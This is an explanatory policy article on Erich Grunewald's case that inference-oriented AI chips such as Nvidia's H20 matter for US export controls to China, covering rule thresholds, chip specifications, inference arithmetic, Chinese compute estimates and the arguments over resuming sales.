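# Erich Grunewald's case that inference chips such as Nvidia's H20 matter for export controls

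## The H20 chip, the US export rules and the claim that inference chips do not matter

The H20 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for such chips, designed it in 2023 to sell in China within US limits on exports of computing power. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 and said three months later that it would license them again. Much of the debate over those decisions was about what the chip is good for. For a chip of its class, the H20 is slow at training AI models but fast at running them. Defenders of the sales argued that such a chip adds little to China's ability to build frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

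Erich Grunewald argues that chips for running models do matter for export controls, because the capability of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, depends partly on the computation they do while running. He is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which describes itself as a nonpartisan think tank, and works there on export controls and data-center security. He also edits The Substrate, a newsletter about AI hardware, and has written several studies of chip smuggling. He advocates tighter controls, and his article *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* argued that the United States "needs to strengthen, not weaken, its AI chip export regime".

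### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for using them to turn text into predictions. Training is the computation that sets the weights. In the first and usually largest stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a unit of text, roughly a short word) across trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A single Nvidia H100, the chip that leading American laboratories bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, would need almost three centuries to do this at its peak speed. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results constantly.

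Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The weights stay fixed, and the model writes one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations in the same example. A single server can often do this. The total computation depends on how many people use the model and how much text it writes for them. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move per second between its memory and its processor, tends to matter more than arithmetic speed, because the chip has to fetch the weights again for each new token.

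Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after pre-training. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the scores are used to update the model's weights. Producing the attempts is inference, although its purpose is training.

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. The limits were based on computing speed and the speed of the links between chips. BIS measured computing speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, and later named the result total processing performance (TPP). A chip needed a license if it scored at least 4,800 and had links of at least 600 gigabytes per second.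 Nvidia's A100, its best data-center chip of the previous generation, narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed a chip that failed just one. It sold China the H800, an H100 with the same speed in AI arithmetic but with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on H800s. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) testified to the House science committee that the final run took 2,788,000 chip-hours.

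BIS closed that route in October 2023. It dropped the test of link speed and put performance density in its place: TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without a density test, a company could have stayed under the TPP limit by selling a larger number of small chips. Density also separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out in its *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*. For data-center chips the revised rule has two bands:

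- In the upper band, BIS requires a license and presumes that it will refuse one for China. A chip falls here with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- In the lower band, the exporter may notify BIS in advance instead of applying for a full license, and BIS can still object. A chip falls here with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

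Companies could freely ship chips that fell below both bands, apart from separate restrictions on certain buyers and uses, such as supercomputers. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited memory bandwidth.

Observers disagree about whether BIS left bandwidth out on purpose. Some evidence suggests it did. The 2023 rule treats gaming chips more leniently than data-center chips, which CSET explains as a way to spare chips that buyers could not easily use to train large AI systems in data centers. If so, BIS was targeting training all along. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, went further and took the free flow of inference chips to be the bureau's settled philosophy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 shipments stopped, says instead in *The H20 Problem* that BIS designed the controls before inference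 became important to frontier development.

The dates support IFP on the first two rules, since OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, eleven months after the revision. They support it less on what BIS did next. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports to all of China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that gives AI chips their bandwidth, as CSIS described in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. By then BIS plainly knew how important this memory was. Yet the restriction covered HBM as a separate component, which Chinese firms could have built into their own chips, while the H20 remained legal to export with the same kind of memory already mounted on it.

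### How the H20 fits under the limits

The full TPP formula in the rule is 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length). The factor of two follows the industry's habit of counting one multiplication and one addition as two operations. In 16-bit arithmetic the H20 can do 74 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, which Nvidia lists as 148 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore

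2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.

The calculation in 8-bit arithmetic gives the same result, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The H20 is 32 points, or a little over one percent, below the lower band, which begins at 2,400. Nvidia built the H20 on the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100 but limited how fast the H20 does arithmetic. Its performance density is 2,368 divided by 814, or about 2.9, which is below the limit of 3.2 for a chip with that TPP.

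The table compares Nvidia's specifications for the H20 with those for the main data-center version of the H100. The speeds exclude the gain from a shortcut for data with many zeros, which doubles the H100's advertised speeds but does not count under the rule.

| | H20 | H100 | Limit in the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989 | through TPP |
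| Speed, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | through TPP |
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,800 | 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips |
| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 19.4 | 3.2 at the H20's TPP |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | none |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | none |
| Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | none (600 in the 2022 rule) |

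The H100 computes 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations found a similar gap in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, where the H200, a later chip with the H100's processor and more memory, is more than six times as fast as the H20. But the H20 has a fifth more memory than the H100 and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* gives the same memory figures for the H20. The links between chips are equally fast on the H20 and the H100. Nvidia had slowed them for the H800 but could restore their speed for the H20 because the 2023 rule no longer counted it.

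Nvidia had samples ready within weeks of the new rule. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, admitted that they had thought the government had "locked down every single loophole conceivable". They wrote that the H20 was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. They published that number before mass production began, so they probably based it more on the specifications than on long use, and it is close to the H20's lead in bandwidth. IFP later gave about the same figure, and Fortune (2025) likewise described the chip as slower than an H100 for training and faster for inference. Nobody in the dispute seriously contests that description, but they disagree about what follows from it.

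### Two claims about the chip

The debate over inference chips intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. According to the Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, some observers took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed. Others noted that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and concluded that the controls should be extended to inference chips like the H20.

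Several prominent defenses of the H20 were not about training or inference. President Trump called it "an old chip that China already has", in a clip that ChinaTalk played on its *EMERGENCY POD*. The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI* reports that Nvidia, responding to a letter from security experts and former officials, said the H20 would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities". "Old" is a fair description of a chip built on a 2022 design, but the H20 is faster than the H100 at inference.

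A more careful defense is available, and it deserves a name:

The deployment-only claim is that selling H20s to China does not undermine US chip controls. On this view, the controls exist to slow China's development of frontier models, which developers make by training them, and the H20 is poor at training.

The policy writer Anton Leicht states the claim best in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He writes that a country that can import only H20s lacks "the silicon to build a competitive frontier model", and that the H20 remains "a chip for deployment, not development". Leicht was reconstructing the case for exports without endorsing it. Jason Hsu holds a related view himself. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground*, a 2026 article for the Hudson Institute, he favors concentrating controls on "advanced AI training systems", very large computing clusters, and military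 or surveillance uses. His view differs slightly from the claim that H20s are only for deployment, since a large enough group of H20s could count as a very large computing cluster.

The premise about the purpose of the controls describes past policy well. Leicht quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in Beijing in 2024 that Washington was focused on "only the most sensitive technology" and was not trying to hold China back. Opponents of the H20 describe the policy similarly. In ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, Venkat Somala wrote that the controls aim at China's ability to train frontier models, and faulted them for overlooking inference. But if the technology has changed, the fact that officials had this aim in 2022 is not a reason to keep it.

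The premise about training is true in a weaker sense than the claim needs. DeepSeek's final V3 run took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, which match the H100 in computing speed. At the same efficiency, H20s would need 6.7 times as many, or about 18.6 million, and a cluster of 10,000 would finish in about eleven weeks. The estimate is rough because efficiency changes with the chip and the size of the cluster. Allen also stresses that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run and the work on the model after it. Still, a company with only H20s could train a model that was strong by the standards of late 2024. It would have much more trouble keeping pace with rivals who buy even more chips, each several times faster, and Leicht's word "competitive" covers that point. But his claim is about a country that has only H20s, and China has other chips. Epoch AI's *Why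 China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts H800s among the main Nvidia chips there, along with tens of thousands of more powerful ones that smugglers probably brought in.

Grunewald disagrees with the defenders about the remaining premise, that training is what makes a frontier model. In *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay for IAPS about computing power in general rather than the H20, he writes that AI companies need computing power for experiments, synthetic training data, reinforcement learning and serving users as well as for pre-training. Leicht concedes that capability now rises with the computing power available for inference, and that the H20 can help to improve existing models as well as run them. He still defends the distinction between training and inference on the grounds that the H20 is bad at pre-training, and that without pre-training there is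 no model to improve.

Other defenders of the sales do not need the distinction at all:

**The sell-anyway claim:** The H20 does add to China's AI capability, but the United States gains more by selling it than by withholding it.

Most of Leicht's essay reconstructs this second position, with reasons that range from the risk of provoking Beijing to the value of keeping Chinese companies on Nvidia hardware. The two claims call for different evidence. Proof that H20s help produce better frontier models would refute the deployment-only claim, but it would not refute the sell-anyway claim, because the sales could do some harm and still be worthwhile. In *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, Hausenloy (2025) warned that the sales let China deploy AI on a massive scale. That warning is compatible with the deployment-only claim, which already grants that the H20 is good for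 deployment. To challenge the claim, Hausenloy needed his further point that AI progress itself was shifting from training toward inference. Grunewald's argument depends on the same point. If it is right, it refutes the deployment-only claim but not the sell-anyway claim.

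## How to test whether an inference chip adds to frontier capability

The case that inference chips matter depends on four conditions. The H20 must generate tokens quickly. Generating tokens must help developers make better models, as well as serve customers. The chip's weakness at pre-training must not cancel out that help. And China must be able to get enough such chips for the effect to matter. Grunewald's part of the case draws on three of his writings. *Compute is a Strategic Resource* covers the uses of computing power, *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) covers the role of memory, and a 2026 forecast for The Substrate provides the numbers. IFP and Venkat Somala, in ChinaTalk, applied the same reasoning to the H20.

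### Writing tokens on an H20 and an H100

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate about 57 tokens per second. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and can generate about 48 tokens. Arithmetic speed hardly matters here because, for each token, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond to do the calculations.

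The H20's lead in this example is 19 percent, close to the 20 percent that opponents of the sales quote. IFP took that figure from the SemiAnalysis article of November 2023, so IFP's figure and the article count as one piece of evidence. Somala writes that the H20 delivers 20 percent more tokens per second, with a 25 percent shorter wait between tokens, "at low batch sizes", meaning when the chip serves few users at once. IFP leaves out that qualification.

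Once a chip has read a weight, it can use that weight for every user it is serving, but it must do the arithmetic separately for each one. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and stays at about 2,100 tokens per second in total, however many more join. The H100 gains another 48 tokens per second with each user. It overtakes the H20 at about 44 users and levels off near 300 users, at about 14,100 tokens per second, which is 6.7 times the H20's limit. Companies prefer to serve many users at once because it makes each token cheaper. The claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster is therefore wrong by a wide margin for short conversations on a busy server.

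Reasoning models change the result, because they write so much. A model keeps a record of every earlier token in a conversation, called the key-value cache, and has to read the whole record again for each new token. Every user has a separate cache, so users cannot share this cost. In a typical 70-billion-weight design the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. With *b* users who each have *c* tokens of text so far, the H100 overtakes the H20 when

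(70 + 0.000164 × *b* × *c*) / 3,350 = *b* × (140 + 0.0026 × *c*) / 296,000.

The left side is the time in seconds the H100 needs to read the weights and caches. The right side is the time the H20 needs for the arithmetic, including comparing each new token with the earlier ones.

| Tokens of text per user | Users at which the H100 overtakes |
|---|---|
| almost none | 44 |
| 2,000 | 53 |
| 5,000 | 77 |
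| 10,000 | about 290 |
| 12,000 or more | never |

A single H100 could not hold the caches for most of these cases. After loading the weights, it has 10 gigabytes left, enough for six users with 10,000 tokens each, while the H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for fifteen. Companies usually spread such a model over a server of eight chips, which has ample memory. The crossover stays at the same number of users for the whole server, as long as the links between the chips are fast enough.

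Whether the H20 can keep its lead in long reasoning on a busy server depends on the design of the model, which DeepSeek has already changed. Somala reports that DeepSeek's method of storing the cache, multi-head latent attention, shrinks it by more than 90 percent. With a cache one-tenth the size, the crossover at 10,000 tokens falls from about 290 users to about 41. Somala still expects memory to be the limit for very long texts. That fits the H100, which can do about 590 operations for each byte it reads. The H20 can do only 74, so arithmetic becomes its limit much sooner.

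Reading a prompt is also slow on an H20. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read them. A 10,000-token prompt takes at least 4.7 seconds on an H20, compared with 0.7 on an H100. This slows down AI agents, which read long files and web pages as they work.

How the chips compare in practice depends on how much of their arithmetic speed companies use. Somala puts typical use at about 10 percent when a chip is generating tokens, against 30 to 50 percent in training. In the simple model, the H100 passes the H20 when it reaches 15 percent of its top speed. At 10 percent the H20 is still ahead, but only if it runs at more than two-thirds of its own top speed, well above what chips usually reach even in training. Although it computes much more slowly, the H20 seems roughly equal to an H100 for long reasoning, better in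 some designs and worse in others.

Memory explains most of the H20's strength at inference. IFP makes the same point with the H200, which is better at inference than the H100 because its memory is more advanced and comes in six stacks instead of five. In *The H20 Problem*, IFP therefore proposes that BIS either add memory bandwidth to its limits or restrict data-center chips that carry the kind of HBM it already controls as a separate part.

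### Four routes from inference to capability

IFP and Somala name four ways that running models can make AI more capable: test-time compute, attempts for reinforcement learning, synthetic training data, and AI agents that do research. They argued for these in early 2025 but didn't measure them. The first three can be roughly tested with DeepSeek's publications on R1, which report results on the same exam, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the chip-hours used to achieve them.

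An inference chip can add to frontier capability most directly through test-time compute. The Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts how OpenAI's engineers showed that o1 did better when it had more time to think. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero solved 71.0 percent of the exam problems when it had one attempt at each. With the same weights, it solved 86.7 percent when DeepSeek let it make 64 attempts at each and took the most common answer. The gain required 64 times as many tokens, though, and every new question requires the extra tokens again. Taking the most common answer also works best where answers are short and easy to compare.

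Reinforcement learning produces a lasting gain. R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the problems before this training and 71.0 percent after. During training, it wrote 16 attempts at each question, and DeepSeek's software rewarded the correct ones.

Writing a token (inference) takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so inference accounts for a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every attempt. Its share of chip time is larger because chips run further below their top speed when writing tokens than when training. At 10 percent of top speed for writing and 40 percent for training, inference takes about 57 percent of the time. Somala's full range for training, 30 to 50 percent, gives a share between 50 and 63 percent. The share will be higher for developers who discard many attempts and train only on the rest.

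This suggests that H20s are worth more to a company with a mixed stock of chips than to the country in Leicht's example, which has only H20s. A company that did all its reinforcement learning on H20s would need more than three times as long as with the same number of H100s, because updating the weights would be slow. A company that also owned H800s could use the H20s to generate attempts and the H800s to update the weights.

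Yet R1 did not need many chips for any of this. DeepSeek later reported that the whole step from V3 to R1 took about 147,000 H800-hours, roughly 5 percent of what V3 had taken, so a shortage of inference chips would hardly have stopped it. Reinforcement learning's share of training then grew quickly. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, indicated that it had spent about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If half of a developer's training budget goes to reinforcement learning, and more than half of that to writing attempts, then over a quarter of the time its chips spend on training is inference.

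Synthetic data from a strong model can be very effective for training another model, but it can take little computation to produce. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own models, and used them to train a much smaller model with 32 billion weights. That model solved 72.6 percent of the exam problems, compared with 47.0 percent for a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Producing the examples took about 5,000 chip-hours by DeepSeek's count. On that evidence, synthetic data is a weak reason to withhold a million chips, although developers who produce far more of it would need far more computation.

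Research agents are the route with the highest stakes, but their effect has been measured the least. Somala argues that a country with more inference capacity can run more agents in parallel and search more ideas, and that early discoveries would make later ones easier. One measured case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and test improvements to programs. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent, a real but small contribution to a frontier model. Somala grants that agents also need training chips to run the experiments they propose, so inference chips alone would help a laboratory only a little. Interest in this route has since grown. In December 2026 the Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* made recursive self-improvement,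 AI that helps to build better AI, central to the debate over controls.

H20s can also help indirectly, by freeing other chips for research. Chinese laboratories are short of computing capacity to serve their users. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes how Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, had to cap daily new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 percent of their earlier number because demand overwhelmed its servers. A company in that position has to choose between using its chips for customers and using them for research. If it can serve customers on H20s, it can keep its faster chips for training. This benefit holds even if none of the four routes adds much, so calling the H20 "a chip for deployment" understates what it does for a company's research.

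### Pre-training and the case of Hunyuan-Large

None of this makes the H20 a good chip for pre-training or answers Leicht's objection that without pre-training there is no model to improve. IFP offers Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in 2024, as an answer. Tencent's published code mentions H20s, and IFP cites an independent analysis which also concluded that Tencent had trained the model on them. But the code mentions H20s only in its instructions for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so it doesn't show which chips Tencent used for pre-training.

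IFP was interested in the case partly because US rules forbid the export of such chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer, defined as a system with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) in single precision within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach that speed and would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken Tencent between four and nine months with fewer than 2,700 H20s. DeepSeek had trained V3, a model of similar size, in less than two months, so IFP concluded that Tencent very likely had a larger cluster.

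The conclusion is plausible, but the calculation is weaker than it looks. IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, a shortened format that Nvidia offers as a faster substitute for single precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the chip does 44 trillion operations per second instead of 74, and the limit rises to about 4,500 chips. With that many chips, Tencent could have trained the model legally in roughly two to five months. DeepSeek's schedule also doesn't show how long Tencent was willing to wait.

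If Tencent did use H20s throughout, 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of their top speed would have finished in about ten weeks, which would support the similar estimate for V3. We could infer little from this about the frontier since then. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 140 times as many. That would take the same 10,000 H20s about 27 years, and 100,000 of them almost three. These figures support Leicht's view of pre-training with H20s alone, though Chinese developers also have other chips.

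### Counting chips for training and for inference

In his forecast for The Substrate, Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing capacity in 2026, counted by the chips' value for training, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a leading Nvidia chip of the generation after the H100 and H200, and counting in B300-equivalents gives a single total for chips of very different speeds. The same chips came to about 670,000 B300-equivalents when counted by their value for inference.

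He built the total from four routes of supply:

- Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 would provide about 60 percent. They depended on a policy of January 2026 that limits sales to China to less than half of US sales of the same chip, as IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains.
- Huawei's Ascend chips made in China would provide about 25 percent. Grunewald thought that a shortage of HBM, more than of processors, held their number down. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* supports him on the processors, for which it found ample factory capacity.
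- Smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Chinese buyers would together provide the remaining 15 percent or so.

The gap between 320,000 and 670,000 arises because older and weaker chips trail the B300 by much more in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth. An H200 counts as about 0.26 of a B300 by TPP and 0.6 by bandwidth, while Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.2 and 0.4. Using Grunewald's shares, the H200s and domestic Ascends add up to 272,000 B300-equivalents by TPP and almost 590,000 by bandwidth, which accounts for most of the gap.

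Grunewald noted that 320,000 B300-equivalents, which would be China's new capacity for a year, could train about six models the size of Grok 4 at once. He also noted that a single OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, would house over 300,000.

Grunewald's total could be too low. It counts only chips that Chinese companies own, not those they rent abroad, though he thought ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, might alone reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimated that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be raising China's computing power by over 60 percent. Grunewald's allowance for smuggling also looks low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If all of them were H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each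 with cooling, that would be over a million chips, or some 280,000 B300-equivalents for training. Grunewald's forecast leaves fewer than 50,000 for smuggling and foreign factories together. Some of the 1.5 gigawatts may have arrived before 2026, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

Estimates of China's total chip stock are even less precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate that China has at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if the chips are busy only 20 percent of the time. About 128,000 of the minimum are for training and research, which leaves more than three-quarters for inference.

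The choice of unit matters most for the H20. A million H20s, about as many as Nvidia made in 2024 according to an estimate that Somala quotes, equal roughly 40,000 B300s by TPP and 500,000 by memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure overstates the H20's usefulness on busy servers, where it reaches its computing limit long before a B300 does. The 2023 rule was designed to limit TPP, but TPP doesn't capture most of what the chip can do for a company that trains reasoning models.

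## How to weigh the arguments for selling the chip

Supporters of the H20 sales made six main arguments, which are hard to reconcile. Some said the chip was too weak to matter, while others assumed it was good enough to keep Chinese companies from buying Huawei's chips.

### Whether the H20 is out of date

Trump defended the sales in August 2025 by calling the H20 "obsolete", according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank. Nvidia also played down what the chip could do. If they were right, the sales would add little to China's capability, and there would be little harm to weigh against the benefits.

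Twenty security experts and former officials had already disputed this in a July 28 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025). The signatories, who included former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip". As evidence, they said it beats the H100 at inference. They cited IFP's report for this and added no new measurements. Tim Fist, a co-author of that report, also signed the letter.

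The H20 is clearly outdated next to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it has now fallen behind Huawei's best chip too. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was about five times as fast as the H20 in 16-bit arithmetic but had a fifth less memory bandwidth. Its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950DT, matches the H20's bandwidth and is more than three times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, according to specifications in Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Trump's remark that China already has such chips is therefore fair about their quality. But China has too few of them, and an older chip still adds capacity when better ones are scarce.

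The signatories also had objections that do not depend on the chip's age, including that every H20 takes up factory capacity that could have produced chips for American developers. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which is more than a million chips at 2024 prices. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has two large processors where the H20 has one, and three times as much memory. A million H20s therefore use roughly as much silicon as 500,000 B300s, or as much memory as about 330,000. This argument is strong when factories are full, but it does not apply to H20s that Nvidia made before the ban.

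The signatories also expected the Chinese military to use the chips. This is plausible, but the military would need only a small fraction of a million H20s and could probably run its models on Huawei's chips instead. A ban would limit commercial AI in China much more than military AI.

### Whether a ban hands the market to Huawei

Lutnick, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and several independent analysts argued that if Nvidia could not sell to China, Huawei would take its customers and invest the revenue in better chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) made this argument in the most detail. It added that Huawei has sold phones and other devices worldwide, which could lead foreign buyers to choose Huawei for their data centers too. People who make this argument accept that the H20 is useful to China.

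The H20 brought Nvidia substantial revenue, $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. Whether Huawei would have earned that money instead depends on how many chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. In computing speed, the 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce. The Council on Foreign Relations had estimated that Huawei would make one million chips in 2026 in its middle case and two million in its most aggressive one.

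Huawei's main constraint is HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its estimate for the year breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
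| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Even the 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in the Tom's Hardware article *China's memory giants have a record year*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. But half of Huawei's chips avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory. This helps explain why Epoch AI's total for Huawei, about 230,000 B300-equivalents by TPP, is almost three times what Grunewald's forecast allowed for Ascends made in China.

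Prices also suggest a shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, after a rise of 20 to 50 percent in two months. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported a 60 percent increase. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300. At $37,000, it offers about half as much.

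If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, banning the H20 does not increase its sales in the short run, and most of the demand Nvidia would have met goes unmet. A million H20s have about the same total memory bandwidth as all 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, but only a sixth of the computing speed. For inference with long texts, resuming H20 sales at the 2024 level could have added almost as much capacity as Huawei supplies.

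The argument is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices give Huawei more money to invest, and buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a reason to help Huawei improve. But Huawei had strong reasons to invest anyway, because the Chinese government has long wanted to replace American suppliers. Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to ease only slowly. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would still produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

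A small share of world production can still be a large share of the Chinese market. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of that market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reported that, according to Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu, the company was selling more AI chips there than Nvidia by the autumn of 2026. The ban cannot fully explain Nvidia's decline, since Washington had allowed sales again and Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy.

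### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has refined for almost two decades. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is newer and less reliable. Lutnick said the administration wanted to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. This plan requires the H20 to be better than what Huawei offers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the chip is obsolete.

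There is good evidence that developers prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also says Huawei could catch up as more Chinese laboratories use Ascend chips and find faults for Huawei to fix in CANN, its software for those chips. Selling Nvidia chips to China would slow that process.

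However, another chip would serve this purpose better than the H20. Chinese laboratories mostly train on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference, where switching is easier. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. H20s would compete with Huawei's chips for this kind of work, but would do less to keep developers using CUDA for training, where developers depend on it most.

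The Rhodium Group raised the more basic objection that if Washington permits better Nvidia chips whenever Huawei improves, Chinese companies gain from supporting Huawei even if they would rather buy from Nvidia. They also have to plan for another ban. In 2024, Beijing had adopted energy-efficiency rules that technically excluded the H20, although it did not have to enforce them.

China's response to the H200, a better chip than the H20, supports the objection. After Washington approved the H200, Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the policy did not seem to be changing China's push for its own AI technology. Brookings compares this with China's treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which Beijing kept out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese competitor, UnionPay, improved, even though Chinese merchants got worse service in the meantime. A strategy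 of making developers dependent on Nvidia works only if they are free to choose its chips, and Beijing was willing to take that choice away.

### Whether the controls slowed China at all

Aaron Ginn, a co-founder of the AI company Hydra Host, argued in the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that export controls had defeated their own purpose, because China had kept making advances while American companies lost influence. Nvidia promoted his argument on social media, claiming that the H20 controls "didn't slow China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*. Others drew a related lesson from DeepSeek, whose efficient models suggested that Chinese companies had learned to manage with fewer chips because of the controls.

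Pottinger and Liza Tobin, who had both signed the July letter, replied in *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), which the Center for a New American Security republished from the Journal. They called the controls a "speed bump" rather than a wall and noted that DeepSeek's founder had named chip controls as his company's biggest constraint. They also wrote that the H20 controls "appear to have been working" until the reversal.

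Neither side could have known the effect of losing the H20. The ban had lasted three months, and Chinese companies had placed large orders before it began. Models released during those months relied on chips their developers already had, so they provide almost no evidence of that effect.

Ginn's evidence is also weaker than it appears. He mentioned that smugglers had brought a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Nvidia's H20 revenue in 2024 was $3 billion to $4 billion a quarter, so the smuggled chips were worth at most about a third as much as those sold legally. In a later letter, which a reader copied below the Tom's Hardware article, Ginn wrote that the Chinese company Z.ai had relied on chips more advanced than the H20. If so, Z.ai's success shows that chips got past the controls, and perhaps that advanced chips were important to it.

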